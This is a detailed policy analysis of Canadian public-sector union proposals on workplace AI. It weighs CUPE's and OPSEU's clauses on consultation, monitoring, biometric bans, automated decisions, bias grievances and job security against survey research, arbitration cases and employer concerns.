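Unions argue that employees know their own work best. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published in November 2026, argues that workers are best placed to identify how AI affects their jobs and what protections they need. The argument is most convincing for faults that appear in everyday use. A physiotherapist will notice that a program keeps confusing two exercises in its notes, while the manager who bought it may never read them. Employees are less likely to spot a security weakness or know whether a competing product is better.

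Early notice also allows time for training. An employer that knows in January which jobs will change in October can train people for vacancies as they come up, and may need fewer layoffs.

Managers at Kaiser worried mainly about speed. They said that delays could harm patient care and frustrate clinicians, that suppliers' information was often confidential, and that busy union representatives would have trouble assessing complicated products. The union side replied that early involvement saves time because staff find design flaws before the employer has to pay for repairs. Kochan and colleagues report that both sides accepted that moving too fast could lead to costly rework. Germany's works councils have had similar benefits and drawbacks. IZA World of Labor's *Do works councils raise or lower firm productivity?* lists better information and more trust among the advantages, and slower decisions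 and the expense of releasing council members from their regular work among the drawbacks.

Early notice of a planned purchase seems to add little burden, because hospitals take months to choose a major system and the union can use the same months. Notice of routine updates is much more burdensome, because the employer may have only a few weeks' warning itself and would have to keep giving notice. Unions would therefore give up little by accepting a narrower rule for updates in return for firm notice before large purchases.

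### Whether consultation changes results for workers

In *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) surveyed 1,634 American union members in early 2025. About 23% said their contract required notice before the employer introduced electronic monitoring or automated tracking. Members who reported contract provisions on such tools were more likely to say they understood them and had meaningful input into technology at work.

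Hertel-Fernandez does not present this as cause and effect. Strong unions may both win these clauses and keep their members better informed in other ways. The answers also depend on what members know about their contracts, and 42% did not know whether theirs had any such provision. About a quarter of members said they understood the tools but had no meaningful input, which suggests information alone does not give workers influence. Members whose unions had prepared to strike were about 7 percentage points more likely to report provisions on these tools, but Ontario's hospital unions cannot threaten to strike.

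German research addresses consultation more directly. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack surveyed 440 companies in 2025 and interviewed works council members at 233 of them. About 53% of the councils took part in introducing new technology, but only 35% in planning it. The researchers associate cooperation with smoother introduction and greater employee acceptance of AI. Acceptance is a limited measure, since employees can welcome a tool that later eliminates some of their jobs. Companies that consult their staff may also be better managed in general.

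*Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment at three German manufacturers that tested whether consultation could improve the design of a system. Workers, managers and works council representatives discussed a simulated program for managing employees and agreed on a version that they believed would keep the productivity gains and make the jobs better. This shows that such a compromise is possible, but the experiment was small, and the participants did not have to work under the program.

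The best evidence on jobs concerns factory robots. *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025) combined German employment records with data on which workplaces had adopted robots, and found that works councils reduced the risk that existing employees would leave or lose their jobs during automation. According to ZEW's *Technologisation*, the study used robot data from 2015 to 2018 to compare similar employees at similar workplaces with and without a council. This is a much stronger design than an opinion survey. But industrial robots are very different from software that drafts notes, and German works councils have legal powers that an advisory committee in Ontario would not have. The finding is stronger support for giving employees' representatives real power than for a right to notice.

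Unions can draw on many existing clauses. A public database run by Public Services International, a global union federation, has grown from about 140 clauses on digital technology in 2023 to more than 500, according to OECD Global Deal's *Responsible adoption of artificial intelligence through collective bargaining agreements*. There is much less evidence on how such clauses affect workers. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker voice and AI adoption* describes a research project that is meant to provide "some of the first evidence" on how worker representation affects the kind of AI that firms adopt, but the project runs until September 2028, 18 months after OPSEU's agreements with the hospitals and the LCBO expire.

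## Limits on monitoring and automated decisions

CUPE also wants agreements to ban some uses of AI, even if the employer gives notice. OPSEU shares the concern about monitoring, but the detailed public wording comes from CUPE's bargaining guide.

The guide would bar employers from collecting or using biometric data (measurements of the body, such as fingerprints). It would also ban facial recognition, emotion recognition and any "human behaviour manipulation tool". The remaining clauses cover who makes decisions about employees and how.

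| Proposed clause | What the employer would have to change | How a breach could come to light | What an arbitrator could order |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biometrics, emotion or facial recognition, or behaviour manipulation | Remove fingerprint clocks and software that scores the emotion in an employee's voice | Employees see a scanner; hidden features may appear only in the supplier's documents | Stop the collection and destroy the data |
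| AI under human control | Give someone the power to override the system | Staff find that nobody can correct an error | Restore human control or stop using the system |
| No decision based only on automated processing | Have a person decide | Approval records show no human review | Cancel the decision and have a person make it again |
| Full explanation of decisions | Keep the data and reasons behind each decision | An employee asks and gets no useful answer | Provide the explanation or cancel the decision |
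| No AI in discipline or discharge | Investigate without AI alerts or scores | The employer's evidence reveals the source | Cancel the penalty and pay lost wages |
| Suspension of a system suspected of bias | Switch the system off when the union files a grievance | The union compares results between groups | Keep the system off or let it resume |

The guide does not list remedies, so the last column reflects the ordinary powers of Ontario grievance arbitrators. Arbitrators can also make an employer produce documents, which matters because employees cannot see most of what software does. Ontario requires larger employers to have a written policy on electronic monitoring, but the policy may not show how a particular manager used the monitoring results.

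### Fingerprint clocks

Unions can challenge biometric systems without an AI clause. In a 2005 case, the shingle manufacturer IKO wanted employees at its plant in Hawkesbury, Ontario, to clock in with a fingertip scan. Only three of the more than 80 people in the bargaining unit turned up to enrol, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Time and attendance technology runs up against privacy*. The arbitrator, Mary Lou Tims, required the union to prove that the system invaded employees' privacy, and found that the union had done so. She then weighed the invasion against the company's reasons. IKO had no evidence that employees were clocking in for each other, security risks at the plant were fairly low, and a swipe card could record hours without a scan.

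The union won, but Tims said she was not condemning all workplace biometrics. An Ontario court upheld the award. According to Canadian HR Reporter, the court noted Tims's finding that the employer's interest did not outweigh the invasion of privacy, even though she did not consider the invasion substantial.

Employers have won similar cases. Rogers (2011), in *Scanning not violation of collective agreement*, reported that an arbitrator decided a steel mill's need for accurate records outweighed small privacy objections. The mill had about 180 workers. In British Columbia, the United Steelworkers lost a challenge to fingerprint clocks at a Canfor sawmill, according to iNFOnews' *B.C. union loses fight over lumber mill's new fingerprint time clock*. Slaw's *Biometric Scanner Ruled Legal in Workplace* describes a B.C. ruling that allowed a scanner but advised the employer to consider exemptions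 on medical and human rights grounds.

CUPE's ban would end this weighing of interests. An arbitrator would only have to decide whether the clock collected biometric data. If it did, the employer would lose even if it had proved that employees were clocking in for each other. Another line in the guide would bar the employer from electronically tracking attendance. Read literally, it would also rule out the swipe cards that Tims preferred.

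The ban could cover more than a local intends. Molnar (2025), in *Surveillance and Algorithmic Management at Work*, a report for Ontario's privacy commissioner, counts typing patterns and gait as biometric data. A program that locks a computer when the typing doesn't match the usual user's would breach the clause. Public employees may still welcome a strict rule on cameras. Charbonneau and Morin, using three Canadian survey samples, found that public-sector workers tolerated workplace cameras less than private-sector workers did.

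"Human behaviour manipulation tool" is vaguer, and CUPE's outline does not define it. It could mean a leaderboard that pressures staff to skip breaks, or a badge sensor that reminds health care workers to wash their hands between patients. *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2024) gives the sensor as an example of helpful monitoring. A local would do better to name the practices it wants to stop.

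### A manager who approves everything

CUPE's clause applies to decisions based "only" on automated processing. Suppose a city's software ranks employees applying for a promotion, and the manager approves its first choice four seconds after opening the file. If the union files a grievance, the city has a good argument that the clause does not apply because a person made the decision. The clause on human control might help the union, but the outline does not specify how much control is enough.

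Slower review may not solve the problem either. *BiasLab* (2026), a paper on measuring bias in language models, cites an experiment in which people who received hiring recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. Without AI, people chose candidates from the different groups at equal rates.

A stronger clause would require the manager to read the applications before seeing the ranking and to write down reasons, and would give the manager the authority to disagree with the software. The employer could also tell the union each year how often managers rejected the software's advice. If they rejected it only twice in 1,000 decisions, the advice might be good or managers might be approving it without review, and the union would have reason to examine those decisions.

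In its brief to senators, CUPE asked for a law barring employers from making significant decisions, such as promotions or dismissals, based on the output of algorithmic management systems. Because the proposal omits the word "only", it would cover the four-second approval, but it might also stop a manager from giving accurate information any weight. The brief improves on the guide by limiting the ban to significant decisions. The guide's wording covers decisions of every size, so a program that offered overtime strictly by seniority could breach the agreement, even though many unions want that rule.

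### A supplier that cannot explain its output

Suppose a hospital uses a model that scores sick-leave requests for signs of abuse. One employee's request scores 87 out of 100, and the hospital refuses to pay for the leave. The hospital can list the data that went into the model, but neither it nor the supplier can explain why the score was 87.

CUPE's clause gives the employee a right to a "full explanation", so the hospital has broken the agreement. An arbitrator could cancel the refusal and tell a manager to decide again from evidence the hospital can explain, such as attendance records and medical notes. In practice, the clause would keep unexplainable models out of decisions about employees but would not affect a model that reads X-rays. This limit seems reasonable, since an employer that cannot give its reasons would have trouble defending its decision at arbitration even without the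 clause.

The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* found that managers often credited such software with improving their decisions, but also worried about unclear accountability and logic they could not easily follow. The survey covered more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries, not including Canada, according to TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025). CUPE similarly complains in its members' guide, *Understanding artificial intelligence*, that employers often do not understand the "black box" behind a program.

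A local should also be careful about accepting a language model's explanation of its own output, which can be fluent but have little to do with how the model produced it. The employer should have to identify the data it used, the factors that affected the decision and the person responsible. CUPE also wants employees to be able to see and correct their data, and to have a person review an algorithm's decision.

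In the 2025 survey by Hertel-Fernandez, only 18% of American union members said their contract required the employer to explain how it would use monitoring data, and only 12% reported a right to correct that data. Members with either right reported more understanding and influence. Members whose contracts limited data collection did not, though such limits may still protect privacy.

### Vehicle tracking and discipline

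According to CUPE's guide for members, some cities feed data on past vehicle movements, speed, braking and acceleration into software that sets routes for garbage trucks and snowplows. Such data could also be used to discipline drivers. For example, a city might put GPS in its plows to find a driver who has an accident in a storm. A year later, a supervisor could search the records and suspend a driver for parking for 50 minutes outside a scheduled break.

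The ban on AI in discipline might not help this driver, because the supervisor did not use AI, but two other lines in CUPE's guide would. One limits the use of employee data to reasons listed in the collective agreement, and the other prohibits the use of "digital data from the workplace" for discipline or discharge. An arbitrator could cancel the suspension and order back pay. The case is harder if the supervisor sees the GPS record, drives to the same spot the next day and finds the driver parked there again. The city could say it relied on what the supervisor saw, so the clause should also cover evidence an employer finds by searching the data.

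Without these clauses, the union would have to argue that the city's use of the records was unreasonable. At Sault Area Hospital, a union challenged a rule requiring health workers to get a flu shot or wear a mask, arguing that it rested on flawed evidence and breached employees' privacy. The arbitrator found the rule unreasonable, according to Westlaw Canada's *Arbitrator holds Vaccinate or Mask Policy to be unreasonable*. But Littler's *Ontario, Canada Arbitrator Upholds Mandatory COVID-19 Vaccination Policy* describes a later case that the employer won under the KVP test, partly because COVID-19 was more dangerous than seasonal flu. Drivers therefore could not be sure how an arbitrator would treat the GPS records.

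However, CUPE's wording of the ban on digital evidence is too broad. If a hospital employee looks up a neighbour's medical file without a work reason, the main evidence will usually be the computer's access log. If one employee sends another threatening emails, the evidence is the emails, and the victim may belong to the same union. The ban would prevent an employer from using either to discipline anyone. A narrower clause could let the employer check existing records after a specific complaint or serious incident, but not search them for misconduct. The union may want those records too, since GPS data can show that a driver was where she said she was.

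### Switching off a system suspected of bias

Ontario arbitrators can already apply human rights law to a workplace. Under CUPE's proposal, if the union suspects systemic bias in any technology and files a grievance, the employer would have to stop using it immediately until an arbitrator determines that it is not discriminatory. Normally an employer can keep using the technology while a grievance proceeds, which can take many months.

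Some AI systems show serious bias. *BiasLab* reports that Wilson and Caliskan, whose research CUPE's brief also cites, tested how language models screened résumés. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of cases and never preferred Black men's names over white men's. Outside applicants are not yet in the bargaining unit, so CUPE's clauses for "employees" may not protect them. The clauses would apply to employees seeking promotions or transfers.

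Proving bias in a single workplace is much harder than proving it in a large experiment. Suppose a hospital's software shortlists 10 of 50 white applicants for promotion and 2 of 25 racialized applicants, or 20% against 8%. Even if the software picked the 12 names at random, two or fewer would be racialized applicants about one time in six. The union would therefore have grounds for suspicion but no proof. The hospital would also struggle to prove that the software is fair, so under CUPE's wording the system would stay off.

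That might be acceptable for promotions, because managers can read the applications themselves. It would be much more disruptive for a system that schedules 3,000 nurses or handles emergency calls, and the guide has no exception for essential services. The word "suspected" also sets a very low threshold. Under a more workable clause, the union would have to present some evidence, only the disputed function would be suspended, and the case would go to an arbitrator within a fixed period, perhaps 30 days.

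The union would need information to present that evidence. In its Senate brief, CUPE asks for laws that would give unions the training data, a list of the employee data in the system, and the system's rules and instructions. CUPE also wants bias audits before an employer uses a system in employment decisions, and every year afterward. New York City already requires an independent audit of automated hiring and promotion tools, according to *BiasLab*. But CUPE would bar workplace systems from processing data on employees' race, gender or disability, which auditors need to compare results. The employer could keep that data outside the system and give it only to the auditor.

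### Stress, pace of work and injuries

CUPE's brief says that AI monitoring can lead to anxiety, unsafe speeds and injuries. One of its sources is Hertel-Fernandez's 2024 report on 1,273 American workers. Of those who said their employer electronically monitored their productivity "all the time", 46% said they worked faster than was healthy or safe, compared with 15% of those who reported no such monitoring. The gap in anxiety was smaller, at 53% against 41%. After adjustment for differences between workers and workplaces, 9.6% of the constantly monitored group had been injured at work in the past year, against 5.2% of the unmonitored group. Only about 7% of the sample, or roughly 90 people, reported an injury, so the injury figures are less certain than those on pace.

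The effects of monitoring seem to depend heavily on the employer's purpose. Among workers who strongly agreed that their employer used monitoring for discipline, 57% said they worked too fast, compared with 14% of those who strongly disagreed. Hertel-Fernandez found no such relationship for monitoring that workers believed was meant to protect their safety or improve their performance. This supports keeping monitoring data out of discipline more than it supports banning all monitoring. Still, workers under pressure may be quicker to see monitoring as disciplinary.

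A much larger European study found weaker effects. *The association between core functions of algorithmic management and work-related health problems* (Müller, Danailova and colleagues, 2026) used telephone interviews with 27,242 workers in 29 countries in spring 2022. Workers said whether their employer used digital devices to monitor them, allocate their tasks or shifts automatically, or have others rate their performance. With each additional function, the odds of reporting a given health problem were 6% to 11% higher. Monitoring was the only function associated with all five health problems studied, including stress, fatigue and injuries. A closer analysis found a significant link with injuries only in Greece and Sweden.

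By comparison, each additional ordinary stressor, such as time pressure or bullying, was associated with 44% to 85% higher odds. A union worried about its members' health might therefore gain more from better staffing than from limits on software. But if software causes some of the time pressure, these results understate its effect.

In *Algorithmic management is associated with psychological distress, musculoskeletal pain, and occupational accidents*, Nilsson, Bodin and colleagues (2025) found larger differences among 978 Swedish drivers and warehouse workers. Severe psychological distress was 2.12 times as common among workers with high exposure to algorithmic management as among those with little or none, and accidents that led to sick leave were 1.92 times as common. But only 84 workers had high exposure, and the researchers recruited mainly through Facebook and Instagram ads, which may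 have attracted workers with complaints.

All three studies surveyed people at a single point in time, so they cannot establish that monitoring caused the harm. Canadian research by Glavin, Bierman and Schieman (2024) suggests that surveillance might cause distress through job pressure, lost autonomy and violations of privacy, because the link between surveillance and distress disappeared once they accounted for these stresses. Surveillance also had a positive direct association with job satisfaction, which offset the harm from those stresses, so some employees may see benefits in it.

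### What employers want from monitoring

Employers often say they need monitoring to check the quality of work, comply with regulations and keep employees safe, according to the California Labor Lab. Some safety uses are easy to defend, such as a GPS device with a panic button for home care workers who face an assault, or a camera that warns someone who is too close to a machine. CUPE's proposal to limit data to purposes listed in the agreement could allow these uses while preventing employers from using the data for discipline. But its guide also includes a ban on the employer collecting any surveillance or monitoring data, which would rule out even these safety uses. The guide then sets rules for storing, correcting and destroying employees' data, so locals can presumably settle for less than the total ban.

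CUPE's requests to the federal government are already more flexible. The Senate brief would permit electronic monitoring when "strictly necessary", using as little data and covering as few workers as possible. In October 2026, CUPE asked for a ban on continuous surveillance and on monitoring during breaks, after hours or in places such as washrooms. A panic button that sends a location only when pressed would easily meet these limits, but a plow that reports its position all day might not. A local that accepts tracking for safety should therefore say so in the agreement.

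Security would need a similar exception. Hospitals have to know who opened a patient's file, and employers need to scan email for attacks. CUPE's limits on keeping and sharing data would allow both, as long as the agreement allowed an investigation after a suspected breach. The guide's separate ban on reading communications with the union might require the employer to exclude those messages from any human review.

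Fraud is harder to accommodate because the ban on biometrics makes no exception for it. In Canadian HR Reporter's *Finger-scanning time-clock system approved by BC arbitrator*, the employment lawyer Michael Penner said the employer had a legitimate interest in stopping people from clocking in and then not showing up or leaving early. A compromise could allow a scanner only where the employer has documented fraud and cards have failed to stop it, which is close to the test Tims applied at IKO.

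The two sides are furthest apart on productivity. Molnar reports that a disproportionate amount of workplace monitoring aims to control workers and increase their output. It may sometimes succeed. *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees' Job Performance* (Zhang, Sun and Jin, 2025), a study of 223 employees in China, found that monitoring improved performance whether managers used it to develop employees' skills or to prevent misconduct. CUPE would prohibit electronic monitoring for "individual work measurement". A city could probably still count the calls answered by its whole information line and use the total to plan staffing, but it could not rank the people who answered them.

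## Protection against job loss

Hornick listed job losses first among OPSEU's concerns about AI, and CUPE's bargaining guide ends with a group of clauses headed "Securing our jobs". The unions and their political allies cite very large numbers to support these demands, but the numbers mostly measure how many people do work that AI could affect, not how many will lose their jobs.

### What the exposure figures measure

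In its brief to senators, CUPE cited Statistics Canada researchers as estimating that the jobs of 31% of workers would probably "dramatically change or disappear" and that another 29% of workers would probably work alongside AI. The percentages match the original study, *Experimental Estimates of Potential Artificial Intelligence Occupational Exposure in Canada* (2024), but the study described them differently. It put about 4.2 million employees (31%) in jobs with high exposure to AI and low "complementarity", meaning that AI is more likely to take over their tasks than to help them. Another 3.9 million (29%) had high exposure and high complementarity, and 5.4 million (40%) had low exposure. The study did not estimate how many jobs would disappear, and it stated that exposure "does not necessarily imply a risk of job loss".

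The exposure score compares what a job requires with what AI can do. It starts from ratings of how closely 52 human abilities relate to 10 uses of AI, such as translation and image recognition. Each occupation's score is an average of those ratings, with more weight on the abilities the occupation uses most. Suppose there were only two abilities: reading, with an AI rating of 8, and lifting, with a rating of 2. A clerk's job that gives reading three times the weight of lifting would score 6.5, and a mover's job with the opposite weights would score 3.5.

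A second score, for complementarity, is higher for jobs in which people meet the public face to face, are responsible for others' health or safety, or could do serious damage by making a mistake. Nurses and teachers therefore fall into the 29%, while data entry clerks and accountants fall into the 31%.

Both scores are relative. Mehdi and Frenette (2026), in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, used the same index and counted a job as highly exposed if it scored above the median occupation, so about half of all occupations will be "highly exposed" however capable AI is. In the 2024 study, the shares were also very similar for 2016, long before ChatGPT. The 31% helps show which kinds of work are closest to what AI can do, but it cannot be converted into a number of layoffs.

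The figure could overstate or understate the risk to jobs. Employers may keep people in jobs that AI could do, because of cost, law or the difficulty of reorganizing. But the researchers warned that their index would become less applicable as AI improved, and AI has since improved a great deal. A separate Canadian analysis from the IRPP, a public policy institute, used another method and concluded that generative AI was more likely to change the mix of tasks within jobs than to eliminate whole occupations. It found the highest risk in clerical and data-processing tasks. CUPE told another Senate committee that women's jobs are at more risk because women hold many clerical and administrative positions.

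### Where the million jobs came from

The New Democratic Party's figure of more than a million public-sector jobs at risk probably began as a count of everyone who works for a government in Canada. A year before Global News reported the figure, the Ontario NDP (2025) referred in a news release to fears that AI could threaten 1.1 million public-sector jobs across Canada unless governments regulated and oversaw it. Two months before that release, *Adoption Ready?*, a report from the Dais, a think tank at Toronto Metropolitan University, put Canada's entire public-sector workforce at just over 1.1 million (Dobbs, Li and colleagues, 2025). The party gave no source for its number and its release does not mention the report, but the matching number and the timing suggest that the figure came from there.

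If so, the NDP counted every government employee as at risk, including firefighters and landscapers. Dobbs and colleagues put 74% of these workers in highly exposed jobs and 49%, or 516,945 people, in the group whose tasks AI is more likely to replace. The 516,945 figure is less than half the NDP's, and it covers the whole country, not just Ontario.

The report's breakdown by level of government is more useful to the two unions. About 52% of provincial and territorial employees are in the more replaceable group, compared with 31% of municipal employees, many of whom do front-line work. OPSEU's members in provincial ministries may have more reason to worry than CUPE's members in cities. The report is little help for hospitals because it seems to leave out most of their staff. Health occupations make up only 1.1% of the highly exposed workers it counts.

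### Losses so far

In a brief to senators, CUPE said it was already seeing job losses among television captioners, medical transcriptionists, hospital dispatchers and food-service workers in long-term care. The brief gives no numbers, dates or employers, so outsiders cannot check how many people lost their jobs or what part AI played. The captioners worked for TV stations, so many of them were outside the public sector.

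The best-documented job losses are in medical transcription. CUPE's *First wave of layoffs for medical transcriptionists set to take place* reports that the Ottawa Hospital sent layoff notices to about 50 transcriptionists and replaced them with dictation software. Most had more than ten years of seniority. They could seek reassignment within the hospital, but those with the least seniority risked ending up without work. The page is undated but relies on a 2011 study of speech recognition, so the layoffs probably came years before today's AI tools.

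More recent data on the occupation fit the union's account but don't prove it. *Job prospects Medical Transcriptionist in the Toronto Region*, from the federal site Job Bank, reported a labour shortage for 2022–2024. A year later, Job Bank's *Job prospects Medical Transcriptionist near Toronto (ON)* reported a surplus for 2023–2025. However, Job Bank groups transcriptionists with court reporters, and a surplus can have many causes, including hospital budget cuts.

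Any effect of AI on employment is hard to see across the whole economy. Mehdi and Frenette tracked employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to December 2025. In the jobs that AI was most likely to replace, employment grew by about 10% for men and 5% for women, which was not significantly different from growth in other jobs. About 12% of businesses used AI in 2024–2025, and about 6% of those, or fewer than 1% of all businesses, said they had cut jobs because of it. These business surveys provide little evidence about hospitals or ministries, and they predate the advances of 2026. National averages also would not show the loss of 50 jobs at one hospital.

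According to the OECD's *New York Hospital Replaces Nurses with AI* (2026), Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx laid off 12 nurses and replaced them with AI software. The nurses did utilization review, which means checking whether a patient's care is necessary. Their union says the hospital violated its contracts. The OECD's page is an AI-generated summary and does not give the hospital's side.

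Stephen Burt, chief data officer for Canada's federal government, also expects AI to lead to "some" job cuts that will vary widely by type of work, Morrison reports in *Some public service jobs will be cut as Ottawa adopts AI*. Burt did not say which areas would lose jobs.

Hospital unions are more immediately worried about funding. In its 2026 release *Millions for ads and a private jet*, CUPE blamed deep staff cuts on provincial funding, not on AI. According to CUPE, the Queensway Carleton Hospital in Ottawa cited insufficient funding and rising costs when it announced 101 job cuts, including 87 nurses. The two causes can overlap, since a hospital short of money has more reason to try software meant to cut costs. A clause covering only job losses "caused by AI" would therefore often lead to an argument about the cause. Most of CUPE's job security clauses avoid that argument because they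 apply whatever the reason for the cut.

### What a strong layoff article already provides

CUPE's hospital members have considerable protection against job loss today. CUPE's *Underfunded hospitals + Artificial Intelligence = clerical jobs under threat* (2026), a leaflet for clerical staff at SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto, sets out the steps clearly. It presents the agreement in the best light because it is meant to persuade non-union employees to join.

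The hospital must first form a redeployment committee with the union to look for alternatives to a layoff. If the committee finds none, the hospital must try to reassign people to jobs with the same wage and a similar shift. It must then offer early retirement packages in the affected classification, followed by packages for anyone else willing to leave. Both pay two weeks' salary for each year of service, up to 52 weeks. The hospital can give notice of layoff only after these steps, and at least five months ahead. An employee who receives notice can "bump" someone with less seniority, taking that person's job if qualified to do it. The hospital must also provide up to six months of retraining if that would let the employee transfer and avoid a layoff.

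Under these rules, the imaginary hospital that wanted to replace five of its eight transcriptionists on October 4, 2027 could not have laid anyone off until February 7, 2028, even if it had finished all the earlier steps by September 7 and given notice that day. Before the notices went out, a transcriptionist with 15 years of service could have left with 30 weeks' pay. If three people had accepted that kind of offer, the hospital would have had two left to lay off, and both might have used bumping rights to move into other jobs.

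An employee who waits for a layoff notice and then resigns gets less, because the separation allowance is capped at 16 weeks. The leaflet gives a higher maximum, 26 weeks, for severance pay under provincial law. Most of the contract's advantage therefore comes from the steps before the notice.

Bumping also moves the job loss to someone else. A transcriptionist with 20 years of service may take the job of a booking clerk with two, and the clerk may end up unemployed even though no software does the clerk's work. The union sees this as a fair way to reward long service, but it does not reduce the number of jobs the hospital eliminates.

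### What CUPE's guide would add

The strongest protection in the guide's section on layoffs is a guarantee that no employee will be laid off. CUPE presents it as one end of a range that also includes redeployment, retraining, and measures that make layoffs slower or more expensive. A full guarantee would prevent layoffs for any reason, including a budget deficit, so few hospitals would agree to one. A local could more realistically ask for a guarantee that protects only current permanent employees, and only from layoffs caused by new technology.

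The guide's article on technological change would guarantee earnings and continued employment, which would have a similar effect. Guaranteeing "earnings" protects employees better than guaranteeing a "pay rate", because a clerk whose week falls from 37.5 hours to 30 loses 20% of her income even though her hourly rate stays the same.

Paid retraining helps only if there is a job to train for. The guide's five training days a year could teach a clerk to use new software, but they are too few to turn a transcriptionist into a laboratory technician. The six months in the hospital agreement are more realistic, but SickKids, which had a $124 million deficit according to CUPE, may not have many vacancies. CUPE also told senators that full-time permanent employees are more likely to receive training than part-time and precarious workers.

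Many people will keep their jobs but do different work. Under CUPE's clause, the employer would have to negotiate a new pay rate when the duties of a classification change or increase, or when the union or an employee believes the classification is wrong. If they could not agree, an arbitrator would decide. This suits AI because duties often change gradually, without a manager announcing a new job. Suppose a transcriptionist now spends the day correcting AI drafts. The hospital may argue that the work requires less skill, while the union argues that finding a wrong dose in a fluent paragraph requires more. Since the negotiation could raise or lower the pay rate, the union would want the guarantee of earnings in place first.

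In locals with a formal job evaluation system, the employer would also have to write a job description whenever it created or changed a job and give the union a copy. The union would have 30 days to object. A local should ask for descriptions to mention any AI system the employee must supervise. Otherwise a description could list "prepares clinical notes" both before and after the software arrives, without showing that the job had changed.

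Employers might also place new jobs created by AI outside the bargaining unit. For example, a hospital might hire three "documentation quality analysts" to check AI drafts and put them in its information technology department. The work would continue, but the people doing it would have no right to the pay or seniority in the agreement. CUPE says that jobs created by AI should be in the bargaining unit, but its guide gives no contract wording and refers locals to their national representative. The wording matters because employers will often describe such jobs as technical or managerial.

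### Whether buying software is contracting out

CUPE also wants to use an older type of clause, the ban on contracting out, against AI. Contracting out normally means giving members' work to an outside person or company. A ban would plainly have covered the case OCEU/CUPE 1750 protested in July 2025, when Ontario's Workplace Safety and Insurance Board eliminated 26 document management jobs and gave the work to Iron Mountain, an American company.

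The guide's version protects members' work "in whole or in part". It lists those to whom an employer could not contract the work out: another company, plant or individual, or a "non-unit employee". CUPE says a clause of this kind can protect members if an employer tries to contract out work to AI systems, although the list does not include software. Canadian HR Reporter described the clause in much the same way as CUPE.

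A union would first point out that the supplier is a company, and that the hospital now pays it to turn recordings into notes, work the hospital used to pay its own staff to do. If the software runs on the supplier's computers and the hospital pays for each recording, the arrangement looks very much like a typing service. The words "in whole or in part" also help the union, because it would not have to show that the supplier had taken over the entire job. The clause is meant to keep work in the bargaining unit, and it would fail to do that if an employer could avoid it by choosing a supplier with no typists.

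The employer would reply that contracting out requires someone else to do the work. For example, a company that sells a dishwasher to a hospital does not wash the hospital's dishes. Everything on CUPE's list is a person, or a place or organization where people work. CUPE published this wording in a 2025 guide about AI and could have added "automated system" to the list.

The rest of the agreement also favours the employer. Under a technological change clause, management may bring in technology that displaces people, as long as it gives notice and follows the other steps. If every such purchase were contracting out, that clause would cover almost nothing. CUPE's own statements also weaken its case. The SickKids leaflet gives AI software as an example of technological change. At the Ottawa Hospital, the union called the dictation software a technological change and raised contracting out in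 response to the hospital's separate offer to let doctors pay to keep their transcriptionists on contract.

The 2020 award about the transcriptionists in Perth and Smiths Falls helps both sides. It supports the union because it means a technological change can also be contracting out. But an employer would say the hospital lost because of Nuance's own transcriptionists, not its software.

| Arrangement | Is it contracting out under CUPE's wording? |
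|---|---|
| An outside firm's typists correct AI drafts | Very likely, as in Perth and Smiths Falls |
| A supplier charges for each recording and returns finished notes with no human involved | Uncertain; the union can say that it bought a service |
| The hospital runs the software and bargaining unit members check the drafts | Probably not |
| The hospital runs the software and managers or doctors check the drafts | Uncertain; people outside the unit now do part of the work |

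The last arrangement could be more promising for unions than it looks. A manager who uses a chatbot to write the letters that a secretary used to write is a "non-unit employee" doing members' work. But an employer does not normally "contract out" work to its own manager, so "transferred" or "assigned" would fit better.

Under the current wording, the employer has the better argument whenever it runs the software itself, so a local worried about AI should not rely on the clause. It could propose that members' work not be transferred to any other person, company or automated system, whoever operates it, if the transfer would lead to a layoff or a loss of hours. Without the condition about layoffs and hours, a ban on transferring work "in part" could cover a spell-checker or an online booking form, and employers would be unlikely to sign it.

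But the condition would bring back the argument about what caused a layoff. A hospital that installed software in March and laid off clerks in September could blame the layoffs on its deficit. The local could ask for a rule that presumes the software caused any layoff in an affected classification within a year of installation, unless the employer proves otherwise. Employers would resist this, but they have the budgets and project plans that would settle the question.

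### Jobs that disappear without a layoff

An employer can avoid nearly all of these protections by not replacing workers who leave. If two of the imaginary hospital's eight transcriptionists retire or resign each year and are not replaced, only two are left after three years. The hospital has given no layoff notices, paid for no packages and retrained nobody. The people who left may be happy, but the bargaining unit has lost six jobs. Unfilled posts have also led to a dispute at the University of Toronto.

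CUPE's minimum staffing clause is the only one on its list that directly addresses job loss. It would require the employer to keep a minimum number of full-time permanent employees. As written, the minimum applies to the workforce as a whole, so a hospital could let eight clerical jobs lapse, hire eight people for other work in the same unit, and still comply. A minimum for each classification would prevent that, but it could also oblige a hospital to employ typists it has no work for. Neither version would protect part-time staff, whose hours an employer can often reduce more easily.

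A fixed minimum also becomes less useful as demand grows. If the number of patients rises by 20% and software handles all the extra paperwork, the clerical staff stays the same size. Nobody loses a job, but the hospital doesn't add the clerical jobs it would otherwise have needed.

Young people looking for a first job would be the most affected, and they are not yet union members. Mehdi and Frenette found that the number of coding professionals under 30 stagnated after 2022, while gains in these jobs went to people aged 30 to 49. This pattern could result from employers keeping experienced staff and hiring fewer beginners, but it could also have other causes. Employment growth was also weak for young people in jobs with little exposure to AI.

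A less rigid approach would require the employer to tell the union about every vacancy it leaves open for more than, say, 60 days, and whether software now does any of the work. This would give the union evidence for the next round of bargaining and keep a department from shrinking unnoticed for years, though it would not save the job.

### The employers' case

The employers' main argument is financial. According to CUPE's leaflet, SickKids must give the province a balanced-budget plan that cuts non-clinical services first. The province announced a funding increase of up to 4% for hospitals in 2026–27, which the union considers too little. If a contract kept a hospital from saving on transcription, it would have to save elsewhere, possibly on nurses. For a union that represents both clerks and practical nurses, protecting one group could hurt the other.

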